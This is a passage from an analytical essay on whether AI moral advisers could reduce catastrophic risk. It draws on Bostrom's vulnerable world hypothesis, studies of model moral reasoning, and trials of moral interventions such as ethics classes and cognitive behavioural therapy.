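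She tells an adviser of Giubilini and Savulescu's kind that she cares most about saving lives, then about openness in science, then about her colleague. The adviser collects what is known about similar results and recommends that she publish the finding but share the method only with vaccine researchers whom a safety board has approved. This may well be good advice, but it depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose the adviser estimates that publishing the method would save 500 lives, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses it to kill ten million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so she should hold the method back. If the chance is really 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 100 lives and she should publish. A tenfold error like this would be easy to make, and she would not see it in a neat ranking of options. She would also get different advice if she had put openness first.

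With the Socratic assistant, she has to speak first, and she says she will publish everything because science depends on openness. It asks who would need the full method to check her work, how she knows that the rival laboratory is close, and whether she would also publish a result ten times as dangerous. If she would not publish that, she has accepted that openness has limits and has to say where they lie. She might see the problem for herself and remember it next time. But a clever person who badly wants to publish can find an answer to every question, and an assistant that leaves the conclusion to her will let her go ahead.

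A co-reasoning adviser would find in her record that two years ago she argued that no laboratory should publish such a method without outside review. She now says she has changed her mind, so it would ask what changed, and whether she thought so before she heard about the rival. If she could point to new evidence about vaccines, it would revise its picture of her. If she mentioned only the fear of coming second, it would tell her that this looks like a pressure she would once have wanted to resist. It could mistake a real change of mind for a response to pressure, or the reverse. She might also trust its account of her too much, a risk that *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) calls "narrative deference".

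All three designs rely on her asking for advice. Her own restraint may achieve little if the scientist in the rival laboratory never asks for any.

### From fewer mistakes to less risk

*Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools*, from the research organisation Forethought, sketches five tools. One, "guardian angels", would warn people, without being asked, when they seemed about to do something they could seriously regret. The others are a Socratic coach, quick expert briefings for anyone facing a decision, personal courses of study, and recommendation algorithms that favour what people value on reflection over what holds their attention. Forethought expects such tools to lead to more decisions that people stand by and fewer avoidable errors. It also thinks that people who are better informed and more in touch with their own values will be more likely to handle the arrival of advanced AI well.

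That last claim connects AI advisers to catastrophic risk, and Forethought presents it as a belief. The steps before it have better support. Giubilini and Savulescu cite a good deal of psychological research to show that people fall short of their own standards through ignorance, haste and bias. An adviser with more facts and more patience could plausibly correct some of this. It is much less certain that people would then act on their better judgement, as Lara and Deckers concede.

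The argument also assumes that the people whose decisions matter most would use the tools and take their advice seriously, and that fewer errors mean less danger. The second assumption is true only of people whose aims are harmless. A government planning a war of conquest also wants good briefings and fewer avoidable errors. Lara and Deckers write that moral corruption now threatens everyone's survival, but they do not explain how their assistant would prevent any particular disaster.

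The argument is strongest for harm that nobody wants. Persson and Savulescu described catastrophes that happen by mistake or as a side-effect of pursuing something else, and the scientist in the example could contribute to one while wishing nobody any harm. An adviser that made her stop and consider the consequences would address the cause. It would help much less when someone intends the harm or accepts it in pursuit of power.

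### How well current models do the job

The designs also assume a machine that reasons well about morality. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* tested 18 openly available language models on two parts of such reasoning. One was deriving a rule for a particular case from an abstract value, for example working out what the sanctity of life requires of a doctor whose dying patient wants help to end his life. The other was judging whether an action complied with the rule. The models assessed reasoning that the researchers supplied and also wrote their own. Human judges had rated the supplied reasoning, and the researchers used those ratings to train an automatic grader for what the models wrote.

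The best model scored 62 out of 100, and the worst scored 25. The models found applying a rule easier than deriving one. When they assessed reasoning supplied to them, the best agreed with the human judges about 71 per cent of the time on whether an action complied with a rule, a yes-or-no question. None agreed more than 42 per cent of the time on how convincingly a rule followed from a value, which had five possible ratings. The models appeared to do better when they wrote their own reasoning. The top-scoring model passed 97 per cent of the time at applying rules and 70 per cent at deriving them. These pass rates are rough, because the grader had matched the human judges in only about three-quarters of test cases.

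Deriving the rule is also the harder part of the scientist's problem. Almost everyone values both openness and safety, but it is hard to say what those values require for a result like hers. The test excluded commercial models and models that reason at length before answering, and newer models have since appeared, so its scores are a poor guide to what an adviser could do today.

*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* tested more recent systems, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3. Five models each played four characters in six dilemmas, with three scripted turns per dilemma, for a total of 360 replies. Raters scored the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities, such as respect for the user's autonomy, recognition of emotion and willingness to challenge. The Socratic character had a higher average score than the Virtue Exemplar, 5.95 against 5.64, but the Virtue Exemplar ranked first, 5.36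 to 4.60, because the researchers multiplied each average by a measure of how even the scores were. Anyone who thinks a moral adviser should challenge more than it comforts could reasonably rank the Socratic character first.

One of the six qualities was value neutrality. An adviser earned full marks for it by declining to say what was right, even when the user asked directly. That seems an odd thing to reward when the user is about to publish instructions for making a virus deadlier. The lead researcher also rated about 80 per cent of the material alone. No real users took part, so the study measured how models talk and could not show whether anyone judged or acted better afterwards. It is also easy for a model to sound wise. In *A moral Turing test*, participants often could not tell AI-written moral justifications from human ones, and leaned more towards the AI's judgements when the scenarios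 were complex.

### Whether users would lose moral skill

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) discusses the philosopher Shannon Vallor's objection that if an AI gives good moral advice, people may stop working things out for themselves. Moral judgement needs practice, and people who hand their moral problems to a machine get less of it. They may become worse at judging, much as drivers who always follow satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. Vallor thinks losing moral skill is more serious, because people who could be just or compassionate only with a machine's help would be diminished as human beings.

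Landes and colleagues reply that it depends on how the machine teaches. If someone tells you that it is raining, your belief is only as good as your informant, but if they point at the window, you can see the rain for yourself. Landes and colleagues favour Socratic designs, in which the adviser shows people the considerations and lets them draw the conclusion, because this gives people an understanding they can apply to new situations. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, likewise argues that AI would be better than human teaching only if it strengthened people's own capacity to decide. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a related remark by the philosopher Sven Nyholm that it is easier to use AI to act as if one were more intelligent than to become more intelligent.

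A Socratic design may not avoid the problem entirely. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry that people who repeatedly read a chatbot's summary of their views will adopt its framing and stop finding their own words. They say it is an open question how far this happens in everyday use. The comparison with navigation shows that one skill can fade, but moral judgement might be more robust because people keep having to use it in daily life.

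The objection has to take a different form for catastrophic risk. Landes and colleagues explicitly ask whether people become better moral agents, not whether they do the right thing, but someone worried about pandemics cares mainly about the latter. If the scientist follows good advice without understanding it, she still keeps the method from people who would misuse it. But her dependence becomes dangerous when the adviser is unavailable, when the situation is unlike any it has handled, or when its owner changes it for the worse. If thousands of laboratories rely on the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once, with nobody left who is used to checking its advice.

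### When the user's principles are bad

Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that their adviser would work equally well for a saint and a psychopath. They therefore propose that a panel of moral experts build in "moral filters", such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. They accept that this would make the adviser unreliable in the rare cases where killing is justified. They think the filters need no theory of objective morality, because liberal societies already enforce some basic rules even on people who disagree with those rules.

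*Beyond Ethical Alignment* objects that deciding where to draw the line is itself a moral stance, so the design brings back the disagreement it was meant to avoid. This matters little where the line is obvious, since hardly anyone would oppose a filter against mass murder. A more practical problem is that catastrophic choices often don't look like killing. The scientist is only asking whether to publish a paper, so a filter against advice to kill might never trigger.

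Lang considers a sincere eugenicist who wants help to live up to his ideals. Lang says one could accept this as a drawback of a useful technology, or exclude views far outside normal moral debate, as commercial chatbots already refuse to help with murder or the release of a disease. He is more convinced by a third reply, that a co-reasoning adviser does not flatter people and makes them examine their beliefs. If bad values survive examination less well than good ones, the eugenicist should end up better than he would have been alone.

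That condition may not hold. Some fanatics have examined their beliefs at length and made them very consistent. Their conduct may be better than their principles, as with Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, whom Lang discusses in another context. Huck believes he ought to hand over Jim, a runaway slave, but he helps him escape and feels guilty about it. An adviser loyal to Huck's stated principles would have urged him to turn Jim in. Similarly, a man who has convinced himself that mass murder is right may be held back only by a sympathy he regards as weakness. Lang would have the adviser support a person's considered view by default, but stay open to the possibility that the conflicting impulse is better. With this man, the adviser would have to recognise that his sympathy is the better impulse, or it would end up supporting mass murder.

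A filter is the safer protection against someone with harmful motives, but it withholds help without improving those motives. The person can also look for a model that has no filter.

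## How many dangerous people would have to change

Persson and Savulescu knew that a few people could defeat their strategy. They wrote that even if only a "tiny fraction" of humanity wants to cause mass harm, a huge population is bound to contain some such people unless humanity is "extensively morally enhanced". They did not work out how extensive the enhancement would have to be. Nick Bostrom came closer in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and concluded that changing what people want would give only very partial protection.

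Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing a crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation if they could.

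Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Whose motives matter for which danger

The residual matters most for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that these few people will very probably devastate civilisation. He imagines that physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Almost nobody would want to, but among billions of people, hundreds would probably each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom, under a delusion, or just to see what happened. A weapon that is harder to make also creates this vulnerability if it is deadly enough,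 such as a germ that five people could produce in a year and that could kill billions.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors with fairly normal motives have strong incentives to cause the destruction. Suppose a new way of tracking submarines allowed a nuclear state to destroy all its rival's missiles at once. Each government might then strike first for fear that the other was about to.

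Type-2b covers damage from huge numbers of people who each do a little harm because it benefits them, as with a much worse version of global warming. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a certain share of her annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became so altruistic that it took 2 per cent, the change would protect civilisation only from technologies whose private benefit fell between those two figures. Altruism seems to help so little here because the example has a sharp threshold, whereas damage to the real climate increases gradually. Bostrom also infers his 1 per cent figure partly from how little people give to charity, and he admits that they might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than they do to help.

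Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that even careful and well-coordinated people would not avoid, because the technology carries a hidden risk. In 1954, American scientists tested a bomb they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion, an error that better motives would not have corrected.

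### Why halving the number might barely help

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Some weapons would need only one willing user to cause a catastrophe, so removing all but one of the dangerous people would not help. Other weapons would need hundreds. Since nobody knows how destructive a future weapon will be, he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. For example, if a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number is about as likely to be one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive.

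He does not show how he gets from there to 5 or 10 per cent. The following calculation is a reconstruction, and he may have reached his figures in another way. Suppose that *N* people would each carry out one successful attack, and that it takes *K* attacks to devastate civilisation. *K* is unknown, but it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on up to some maximum *M*, which is at least as large as *N*. The probability that *N* attackers are enough is then log₁₀(*N*) / log₁₀(*M*). Halving *N* subtracts log₁₀(2), or 0.301, from the top of that fraction, so it reduces the risk by a proportion of

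0.301 / log₁₀(*N*).

The formula no longer includes the maximum. With 1,000 attackers, halving their number reduces the risk by 10 per cent, and with a million attackers it does so by 5 per cent. Elsewhere, Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, and under the formula, halving that number reduces the risk by 7.7 per cent.

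The reduction is small because halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed to destroy civilisation lies between the old total and the new one. If 4,000 of 8,000 would-be attackers change their minds, that saves civilisation only from weapons that need between 4,001 and 8,000 attacks. The remaining 4,000 attackers are still enough if the weapon is deadlier, and the original 8,000 were already too few if it is weaker. In this model, halving the risk would mean changing the minds of almost 99 per cent of the 8,000, leaving about 90.

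Bostrom's examples are even less encouraging. About 1.2 billion deaths would meet his definition of devastation, so a weapon that killed a million people per attack would have to be used about 1,200 times. The deadlier weapons on his list would need fewer attacks. If 8,000 people would succeed, halving their number would leave 4,000, which is still enough to cause devastation in all five cases. In practice, many of them would fail or never get the weapon, so the *N* in the formula should be the number who would succeed, which may be far below 8,000.

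Bostrom expects little from changing preferences, so he puts more weight on preventive policing and global governance. Police who can detect preparations for an attack can stop it whatever the attacker wants, and they don't have to know in advance who is dangerous. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers decide whether to intervene. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Even perfect policing would not stop a government from launching its own missiles, so he thinks the world would also need institutions that can make states cooperate. He acknowledges that both remedies could lead to tyranny and deliberately leaves aside most of the arguments against them. He therefore ranks the approaches by how much protection each could give if it worked, and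 does not claim to have shown that the world should adopt these two remedies.

### If successful attacks are rare

Halving the residual looks much better if one successful attack is enough and the main uncertainty is whether anyone will manage it. Let *L* be the expected number of successes over some period, such as a century. If the attempts are independent of one another, the probability of at least one success is 1 − e^(−*L*). Halving the number of people who try also halves *L*, with these results:

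| Expected successes (*L*) | Risk before | Risk after halving *L* | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 8% |

These figures only illustrate the model, since nobody knows the true value of *L*, but they show that Bostrom's pessimism comes partly from his definition. He counts a technology as a Type-1 vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely, which puts it near the bottom of the table. Someone who thinks would-be mass killers will usually fail, as they have so far, would use the rows nearer the top, where removing half the attackers removes about half the danger.

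Even in the worse cases, having fewer attackers would delay a catastrophe. If *L* is 0.02 per year, the average wait for one is 50 years, and halving the number of attackers extends it to 100. The risk over a full century falls only from 86 to 63 per cent, but the extra years might be enough to develop a vaccine or a better way of detecting the weapon.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Bostrom expects the first attack with an easy weapon to inspire others, and school shootings seem to spread this way. If one attack leads to several more, preventing the first is worth more than the table suggests. But the table also assumes that somebody has already halved the residual, and nobody knows how to find these people, let alone change half of them.

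### Moving everyone a little

The best reply to Bostrom's objection is that a tool with a billion users might not need to find the dangerous people. If it makes the whole population slightly less willing to do harm, the number of people at the extreme may fall by a much larger proportion.

Suppose that willingness to commit mass murder follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that only people more than 4.5 standard deviations above the average would do it. That is 3.4 people per million, or about 27,000 in a world of eight billion. If everyone became less willing by 0.2 standard deviations, a change that would be hard to notice in any one person, only 1.3 people per million, or about 10,000, would still be past the threshold. This small shift in the average would reduce the number of dangerous people by more than 60 per cent.

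An intervention could also increase the number of people past the threshold by widening the spread of the curve, which could happen if some people become gentler while others resent the moralising and harden. If the average stays the same but the spread grows by 5 per cent, the number rises from 3.4 to about 9 per million. If the spread grows by 5 per cent and the average falls by 0.2 standard deviations, the number is 3.8 per million, slightly more than before the intervention, even though a study that measured only the average would show an improvement.

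These numbers are also illustrative. Nobody has measured where people fall on a scale of willingness to commit mass murder, and a bell curve that describes ordinary people well can be badly wrong about one person in a million. More importantly, the calculation works only if the people in the tail improve along with everyone else. They may be dangerous because of a delusion, or because they belong to a closed group that tells them whom to trust. A tool that makes ordinary users a little kinder may not affect them, if they use it at all. In that case, the average would improve but the number of dangerous people would stay the same.

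Under this assumption, if all 27,000 people had a usable weapon, cutting their number to about 10,000 would reduce the risk by only about 9 per cent in the reconstruction of Bostrom's estimate. If successes are rare, as in the top row of the table, the same cut would reduce the risk by about 60 per cent. The reply is therefore much more convincing for the present, when few people could carry out such an attack, than for a world in which anyone could.

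Bostrom, citing Persson and Savulescu, also mentions that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become cooperative enough to support stronger institutions. This could help without any change in the dangerous people, if voters accepted a treaty or paid for a safeguard that they now reject. It would require a majority in enough countries, which is a lot of people, but it could work even if many others did not change.

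### When dangerous people think they are right

In *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017), published under the name Phil Torres, Émile Torres argues that moral bioenhancement could appreciably increase the threat from some kinds of malicious people while reducing it from others. The argument so far has assumed that moral improvement would make dangerous people less dangerous. Torres concludes that such treatments should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public.

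*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) helps explain how better motives could backfire. Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone had one. Most states and political terrorists would not, because they want to rule or change the world and need it to survive. To want human extinction, someone would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead. Torres thinks the largest group of potential button-pressers consists of people with private grievances, like the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. Others would press it for a cause. A radical environmentalist might reason that humans are wiping out other species and that removing humans would save them. Members of an apocalyptic sect may believe that God requires the destruction of the world, which gives them what Torres calls a "grandiose sense of moral urgency". The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo,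 which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to help bring about a final world war.

Persson and Savulescu want enhancement to strengthen people's desire to do what they think is right. This might restrain a teenager who wants revenge and knows it is wrong. But it might also make an environmentalist who believes that humanity ought to disappear more determined and more willing to die for the cause. Extra sympathy would not reliably stop him either, if he feels it mainly for animals. Persson and Savulescu accept that moral reasoning has to guide the stronger motives, but here it would have to persuade someone who may have spent years defending his conclusion.

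Compulsory treatment would reach people who need restraint but would never volunteer for treatment, though it would also reach the fanatics. An AI adviser cannot be compulsory in the same way, because nobody can make a person take a conversation seriously. If Torres's worry extends to such advisers, it applies most to those that help users live up to their convictions without examining those convictions.

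These people differ in their aims as well as their motives. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes those who want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, provoke an apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. Someone who wants to end industrial society may see the resulting deaths as regrettable but necessary, and an argument about those deaths has some chance of persuading him, but it has no chance of persuading someone whose aim is to kill.

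### Where dangerous people come from

Bostrom says little about how people join the apocalyptic residual. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that its membership is not fixed. People join because of their experiences, so the right policy could prevent some of them from joining. He thinks totalitarianism is an important cause, because totalitarian regimes radicalise some people who embrace their cult of death and others who suffer under it and lose all sympathy for mankind. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. As a student during China's Cultural Revolution, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death. She comes to despise humanity and later invites hostile aliens to invade the Earth.

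He therefore recommends opposing totalitarian movements and helping radicalised people abandon their views. He suspects that those who turned against humanity because they hated tyranny still have a moral core that would make this easier. These suggestions are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. Scholars have described the morbid side of totalitarian ideology at length, but we cannot learn from a novel what proportion of would-be mass killers that ideology produces. Most of the individual attackers Torres discusses lived in the United States, which suggests that a free country can produce them too.

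Ćirković also warns that Bostrom's surveillance could enlarge the residual. Closer monitoring might push a state towards totalitarianism, which would radicalise more people and seem to justify even closer monitoring. How much this matters depends on what share of attacks the surveillance stops. If it stopped 99 per cent of attacks but doubled the number of attackers, successful attacks would still fall by 98 per cent. If it stopped only 40 per cent, the same doubling would raise them by 20 per cent. Ćirković's worry is therefore most serious for incomplete, unpopular surveillance, which is what governments would probably build first.

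He accepts that the residual may never shrink to zero, but adds that even a Type-1 attack probably needs a minimum number of people working together. This would make partial success much more valuable. If an attack needs five willing people to find one another by chance, halving the residual leaves only about one-thirty-second as many possible groups of five. Real conspirators don't meet by chance, though. Aum Shinrikyo was an organised religion with a leader and recruits, and an organisation like that could replace a member who lost faith. But a member who has a change of heart could also stop the attack by betraying the others.

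### People who already have the power

Fewer people would have to change when only a few can cause the catastrophe. Bostrom writes that the actors in a Type-2a vulnerability may be two superpowers or a handful of states, so a change in even a few of them could be very helpful. If two nuclear rivals regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do, a weapon that made a first strike safe would be much less alarming. He thinks such a change would be difficult, but easier than persuading nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

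Suppose that two leaders in a crisis each have an independent 10 per cent chance of ordering a first strike. The chance of war is then 19 per cent. If only one of them becomes more patient, and her chance falls to 5 per cent, the chance of war falls by almost a quarter, to 14.5 per cent. Real leaders react to each other, so the benefit could be larger if her rival notices and calms down, or it could disappear if he takes her patience for weakness.

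Most leaders are easy to identify and do not want a catastrophe, so better judgement could help them. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, though some scholars think the danger of nuclear war has always been very low. If Kennedy was even roughly right, the temperament of a few men during those two weeks mattered more to the survival of civilisation than that of almost anyone else alive.

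But more people than the heads of government would have to change. According to a former American war planner whom Bostrom cites, presidents had delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several ranks down during part of the Cold War. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Any programme to improve leaders would have to include the officers and ministers who might suddenly replace them, and start again with their successors.

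Some leaders want to do terrible things. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that such people are a neglected source of catastrophic risk. They describe these people using four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Many people have these traits to some degree, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with those who have some of them to an extreme degree, and give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. People who crave power and have few scruples may be more likely to get it, and once they have it they may start wars, ignore warnings or impose a lasting tyranny.

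Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that some of this evidence is weak. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters, and political instability or extreme ideologies may explain the disasters better. On the other side, they mention autocrats such as Mikhail Gorbachev who used their power comparatively well, and a study by Gallagher and Allen finding that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. Character seems to matter when institutions leave a leader free to act on it.

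Moral improvement is unlikely to work on malevolent leaders. Althaus and Baumann report that malevolence has no established treatment and that malevolent traits seem fairly stable through life. They also think a callous, manipulative person who controls his impulses is probably more dangerous than a callous, impulsive one. Advice that taught a callous man patience without making him care about anyone could therefore make him more dangerous, since it might help him stay out of prison long enough to win office.

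Their main proposal is to keep such people out of power by developing tests of malevolence that are hard to cheat. Questionnaires won't work, because the most dangerous candidates are clever enough to lie and have good reason to. Asking former colleagues might work better. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in *Risks from malevolent actors* that it only "sometimes" recommends this field, because it knows of fewer promising things to do there than in its top-priority areas. Even so, screening requires much less change in people than moral improvement does, since voters and parties can reject a dangerous candidate without reforming him.

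Moral improvement may have more effect on the people around such a leader than on the leader himself. A tyrant needs generals to pass on his orders and officials to carry them out, and many of them have ordinary consciences. If enough of them refuse, his motives matter less.

### Keeping the means out of reach

Restricting access to a weapon also protects people without changing anyone's motives. Suppose again that one person in a million would use a weapon capable of devastating civilisation. If all eight billion people could get it, there would be about 8,000 attackers. If only 10,000 specialists could, and they were no more likely than other people to use it, the expected number of attackers would be 0.01. That is a reduction by a factor of 800,000, whereas halving the proportion of people willing to use the weapon would only halve the number of attackers.

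Bostrom thinks this can work for a while. A new weapon may at first require special equipment and years of training, and until that changes, closer screening of people who apply to work in certain laboratories could noticeably reduce the risk. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the United States tightened its checks on staff who handle dangerous germs. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in the present rules. A dangerous person can look for a country with laxer ones, and the rules mostly control samples of germs, while biological information and technology are becoming the greater concern. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

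How long such controls last depends on what makes a weapon hard to build. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that the American weapons designer Ted Taylor thought a crude nuclear bomb was alarmingly simple to design. The main obstacle was getting the plutonium, which is hard to make and which governments guard. A weapon is harder to control when the main obstacle is expertise, because knowledge is easy to copy.

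AI threatens the second kind of control much more than the first. A chatbot cannot supply plutonium, but it can explain a technique to someone without the training and help when the first attempt fails. Nielsen accepted that AI would make technology available to more people, but he expected specialists to gain most from it, because even telling a machine what to build takes considerable expertise. This was a fair point in 2023, but it has weakened as models have learned to work from vaguer instructions. In the example above, if AI enabled ten million people to do what 10,000 specialists can do now, the expected number of attackers would rise from 0.01 to 10. Moral improvement alone would have to change 99.9 per cent of the people willing to attack to return the number to 0.01.

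A company that reliably stops its model from teaching such techniques is therefore likely to prevent more misuse than one that tries to improve its users' characters. But the two measures can support each other. While only a few thousand people are capable of an attack, the expected number of successful attacks is small, so changing half of the willing people removes about half of the risk. Those few thousand also work in known laboratories, where colleagues may notice that something is wrong. Once everyone has the means, efforts at moral improvement have to reach strangers all over the world, and even if they do, they reduce the risk by much less.

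## What earlier attempts to change moral behaviour achieved

Halving the number of people willing to use a terrible weapon would be an extraordinary result for any attempt at moral improvement. Researchers have tried to improve the morals of less dangerous people with drugs, meditation, philosophy classes and therapy, all without AI, and some recorded what people did afterwards as well as what they said. Their results give a rough idea of how much an AI adviser might achieve.

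### Drugs and meditation

The best-known drug experiments concern serotonin, which carries signals between nerve cells. In 2010, the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin. Compared with a placebo, the drug made them less likely to approve of harming one person to save several others, and less likely to reject unfair offers in a game about dividing money. Either change may not be an improvement. A utilitarian would say the first made their judgement worse, and accepting unfair offers lets selfish people profit. A single-dose experiment also cannot show whether a drug would have a lasting effect on anyone's character.

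Oxytocin once looked more promising, because a 2005 experiment found that a nasal spray of it made people entrust more money to strangers. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with many more participants and found no overall effect. If oxytocin does work but makes users favour their own group, it has the fault that Fabiano fears in any drug that makes individuals more cooperative.

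Meditation has a similar record. In 2018, Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil combined the results of randomised trials of its social benefits. Meditation seemed to increase compassion and empathy, but it did not reduce aggression or prejudice. The gain in compassion appeared only when the meditation teacher was a co-author of the study, and only when the control group was on a waiting list. This suggests that some participants were reporting what they thought the researchers hoped to hear.

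### Ethics classes and what students buy

If moral reasoning improved conduct, we might expect ethics professors to behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust looked for such a difference. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, recount that ethicists were no better than other professors at giving to charity, answering students' emails, returning library books or keeping in touch with their mothers. Philosophy professors were much more likely than others to say that eating meat is wrong, but they reported eating it about as often. An obvious weakness of these comparisons is that people who choose to study ethics may already differ from their colleagues.

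Experiments avoid that problem, but for a long time there were hardly any. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found two studies of honesty in the laboratory and two of donations to student charities. Together, the four studies showed no overall effect of ethics teaching, though he thought the evidence was too limited for a firm conclusion.

He therefore predicted that a class on the ethics of eating meat would not detectably change what students ate. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who had both taught the subject, predicted that it would. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested this in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). They divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read a ten-page article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch a short film that included scenes from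 factory farms. The other group did the same kind of work on charitable giving.

The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. The drop, roughly one meat purchase in seven, lasted at least several weeks. The groups differed more in their opinions, with 43 per cent of the meat group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

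Schwitzgebel had lost his bet, but it was not clear that the argument had caused the change. Vegetarians had led all the discussions about meat, so the teachers' example might have influenced students. The second trial used teachers with varied diets and showed the film to only half the students. Meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases among 113 students who took the class, but did not fall among 226 who did not take it. The film made no detectable difference to opinions, though it may have strengthened the effect on purchases. The pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and colleagues from finding out whether the change lasted a year.

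An earlier trial at another college followed 215 economics students for a full academic year. About 55 minutes of teaching on how meat affects the climate and health reduced the share of purchases containing meat from about 58 to 54 per cent. By the end of the year, the share had risen almost to its original level.

These trials show that an hour of argument can change conduct, which many people had doubted. But meat is an unusually easy case. Many students had no settled view about it, they chose a meal several times a day, and there was usually another dish on the menu. They could also see at once which decisions the argument was about. A government that gives up a weapon, or a man who gives up a plan for revenge, makes a much larger sacrifice.

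### The Chicago trials

The best evidence about serious wrongdoing comes from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question their automatic thoughts. Therapists have long used it for depression and anxiety. Becoming a Man, a programme from the Chicago charity Youth Guidance, uses elements of CBT with teenage boys, who miss a lesson once a week to spend an hour in a small group with a counsellor.

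Heller, Shah and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking, Fast and Slow?*, tested the programme in two randomised trials in poor parts of the city. The first covered 2,740 boys in 18 schools and ran for one school year. The second covered 2,064 boys in nine schools and ran for two school years. About half of the boys offered a place came to at least one session. The researchers estimated the effect on these boys by comparing them with boys in the control group who would have come if invited.

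Taking part reduced arrests for violent crime by 45 per cent during the first trial and by 50 per cent during the second year of the other trial. Arrests of all kinds fell by 28 and 35 per cent in the same periods. Arrests for disorderly conduct and for disobeying an officer did not change. Staying calm with police officers should help most to prevent those arrests, so the results don't seem to be explained by boys learning to avoid arrest without committing fewer crimes.

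After the first programme ended, its effect on arrests shrank and was no longer statistically significant. However, 45 per cent of the boys who took part graduated on time, whereas about 38 per cent would have done so without the programme. The researchers had no later data for the second trial.

Heller and colleagues also studied a detention centre for young people awaiting trial. Staff in some units held group CBT sessions twice a day, at times when residents had usually watched television. In 2,693 randomly assigned admissions, treatment reduced the chance of returning to the centre within 18 months by 16 percentage points, or 21 per cent. Those units also rewarded good behaviour and required better-educated staff, so the sessions may not explain the whole reduction.

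Two further trials of Becoming a Man were disappointing. According to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018), boys in one of them did slightly worse, if anything, at school and in their arrest records. In the other, most kinds of arrest fell, but so did engagement with school, and chance could explain most of the changes. Across all four trials, with 9,804 boys, the estimated reduction in violent-crime arrests ranges from 19 to 37 per cent, depending on how the researchers combined the data, and only the 37 per cent estimate is statistically significant.

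Fewer boys in the later trials had been arrested before, but this did not seem to account for the difference, and neither did anything the Crime Lab found in how counsellors ran the sessions. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Becoming a Man*, a summary of the project, reports that the programme has attracted more than $100 million in new public investment since the first study. A company that released a moral adviser to a billion people after two successful trials could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

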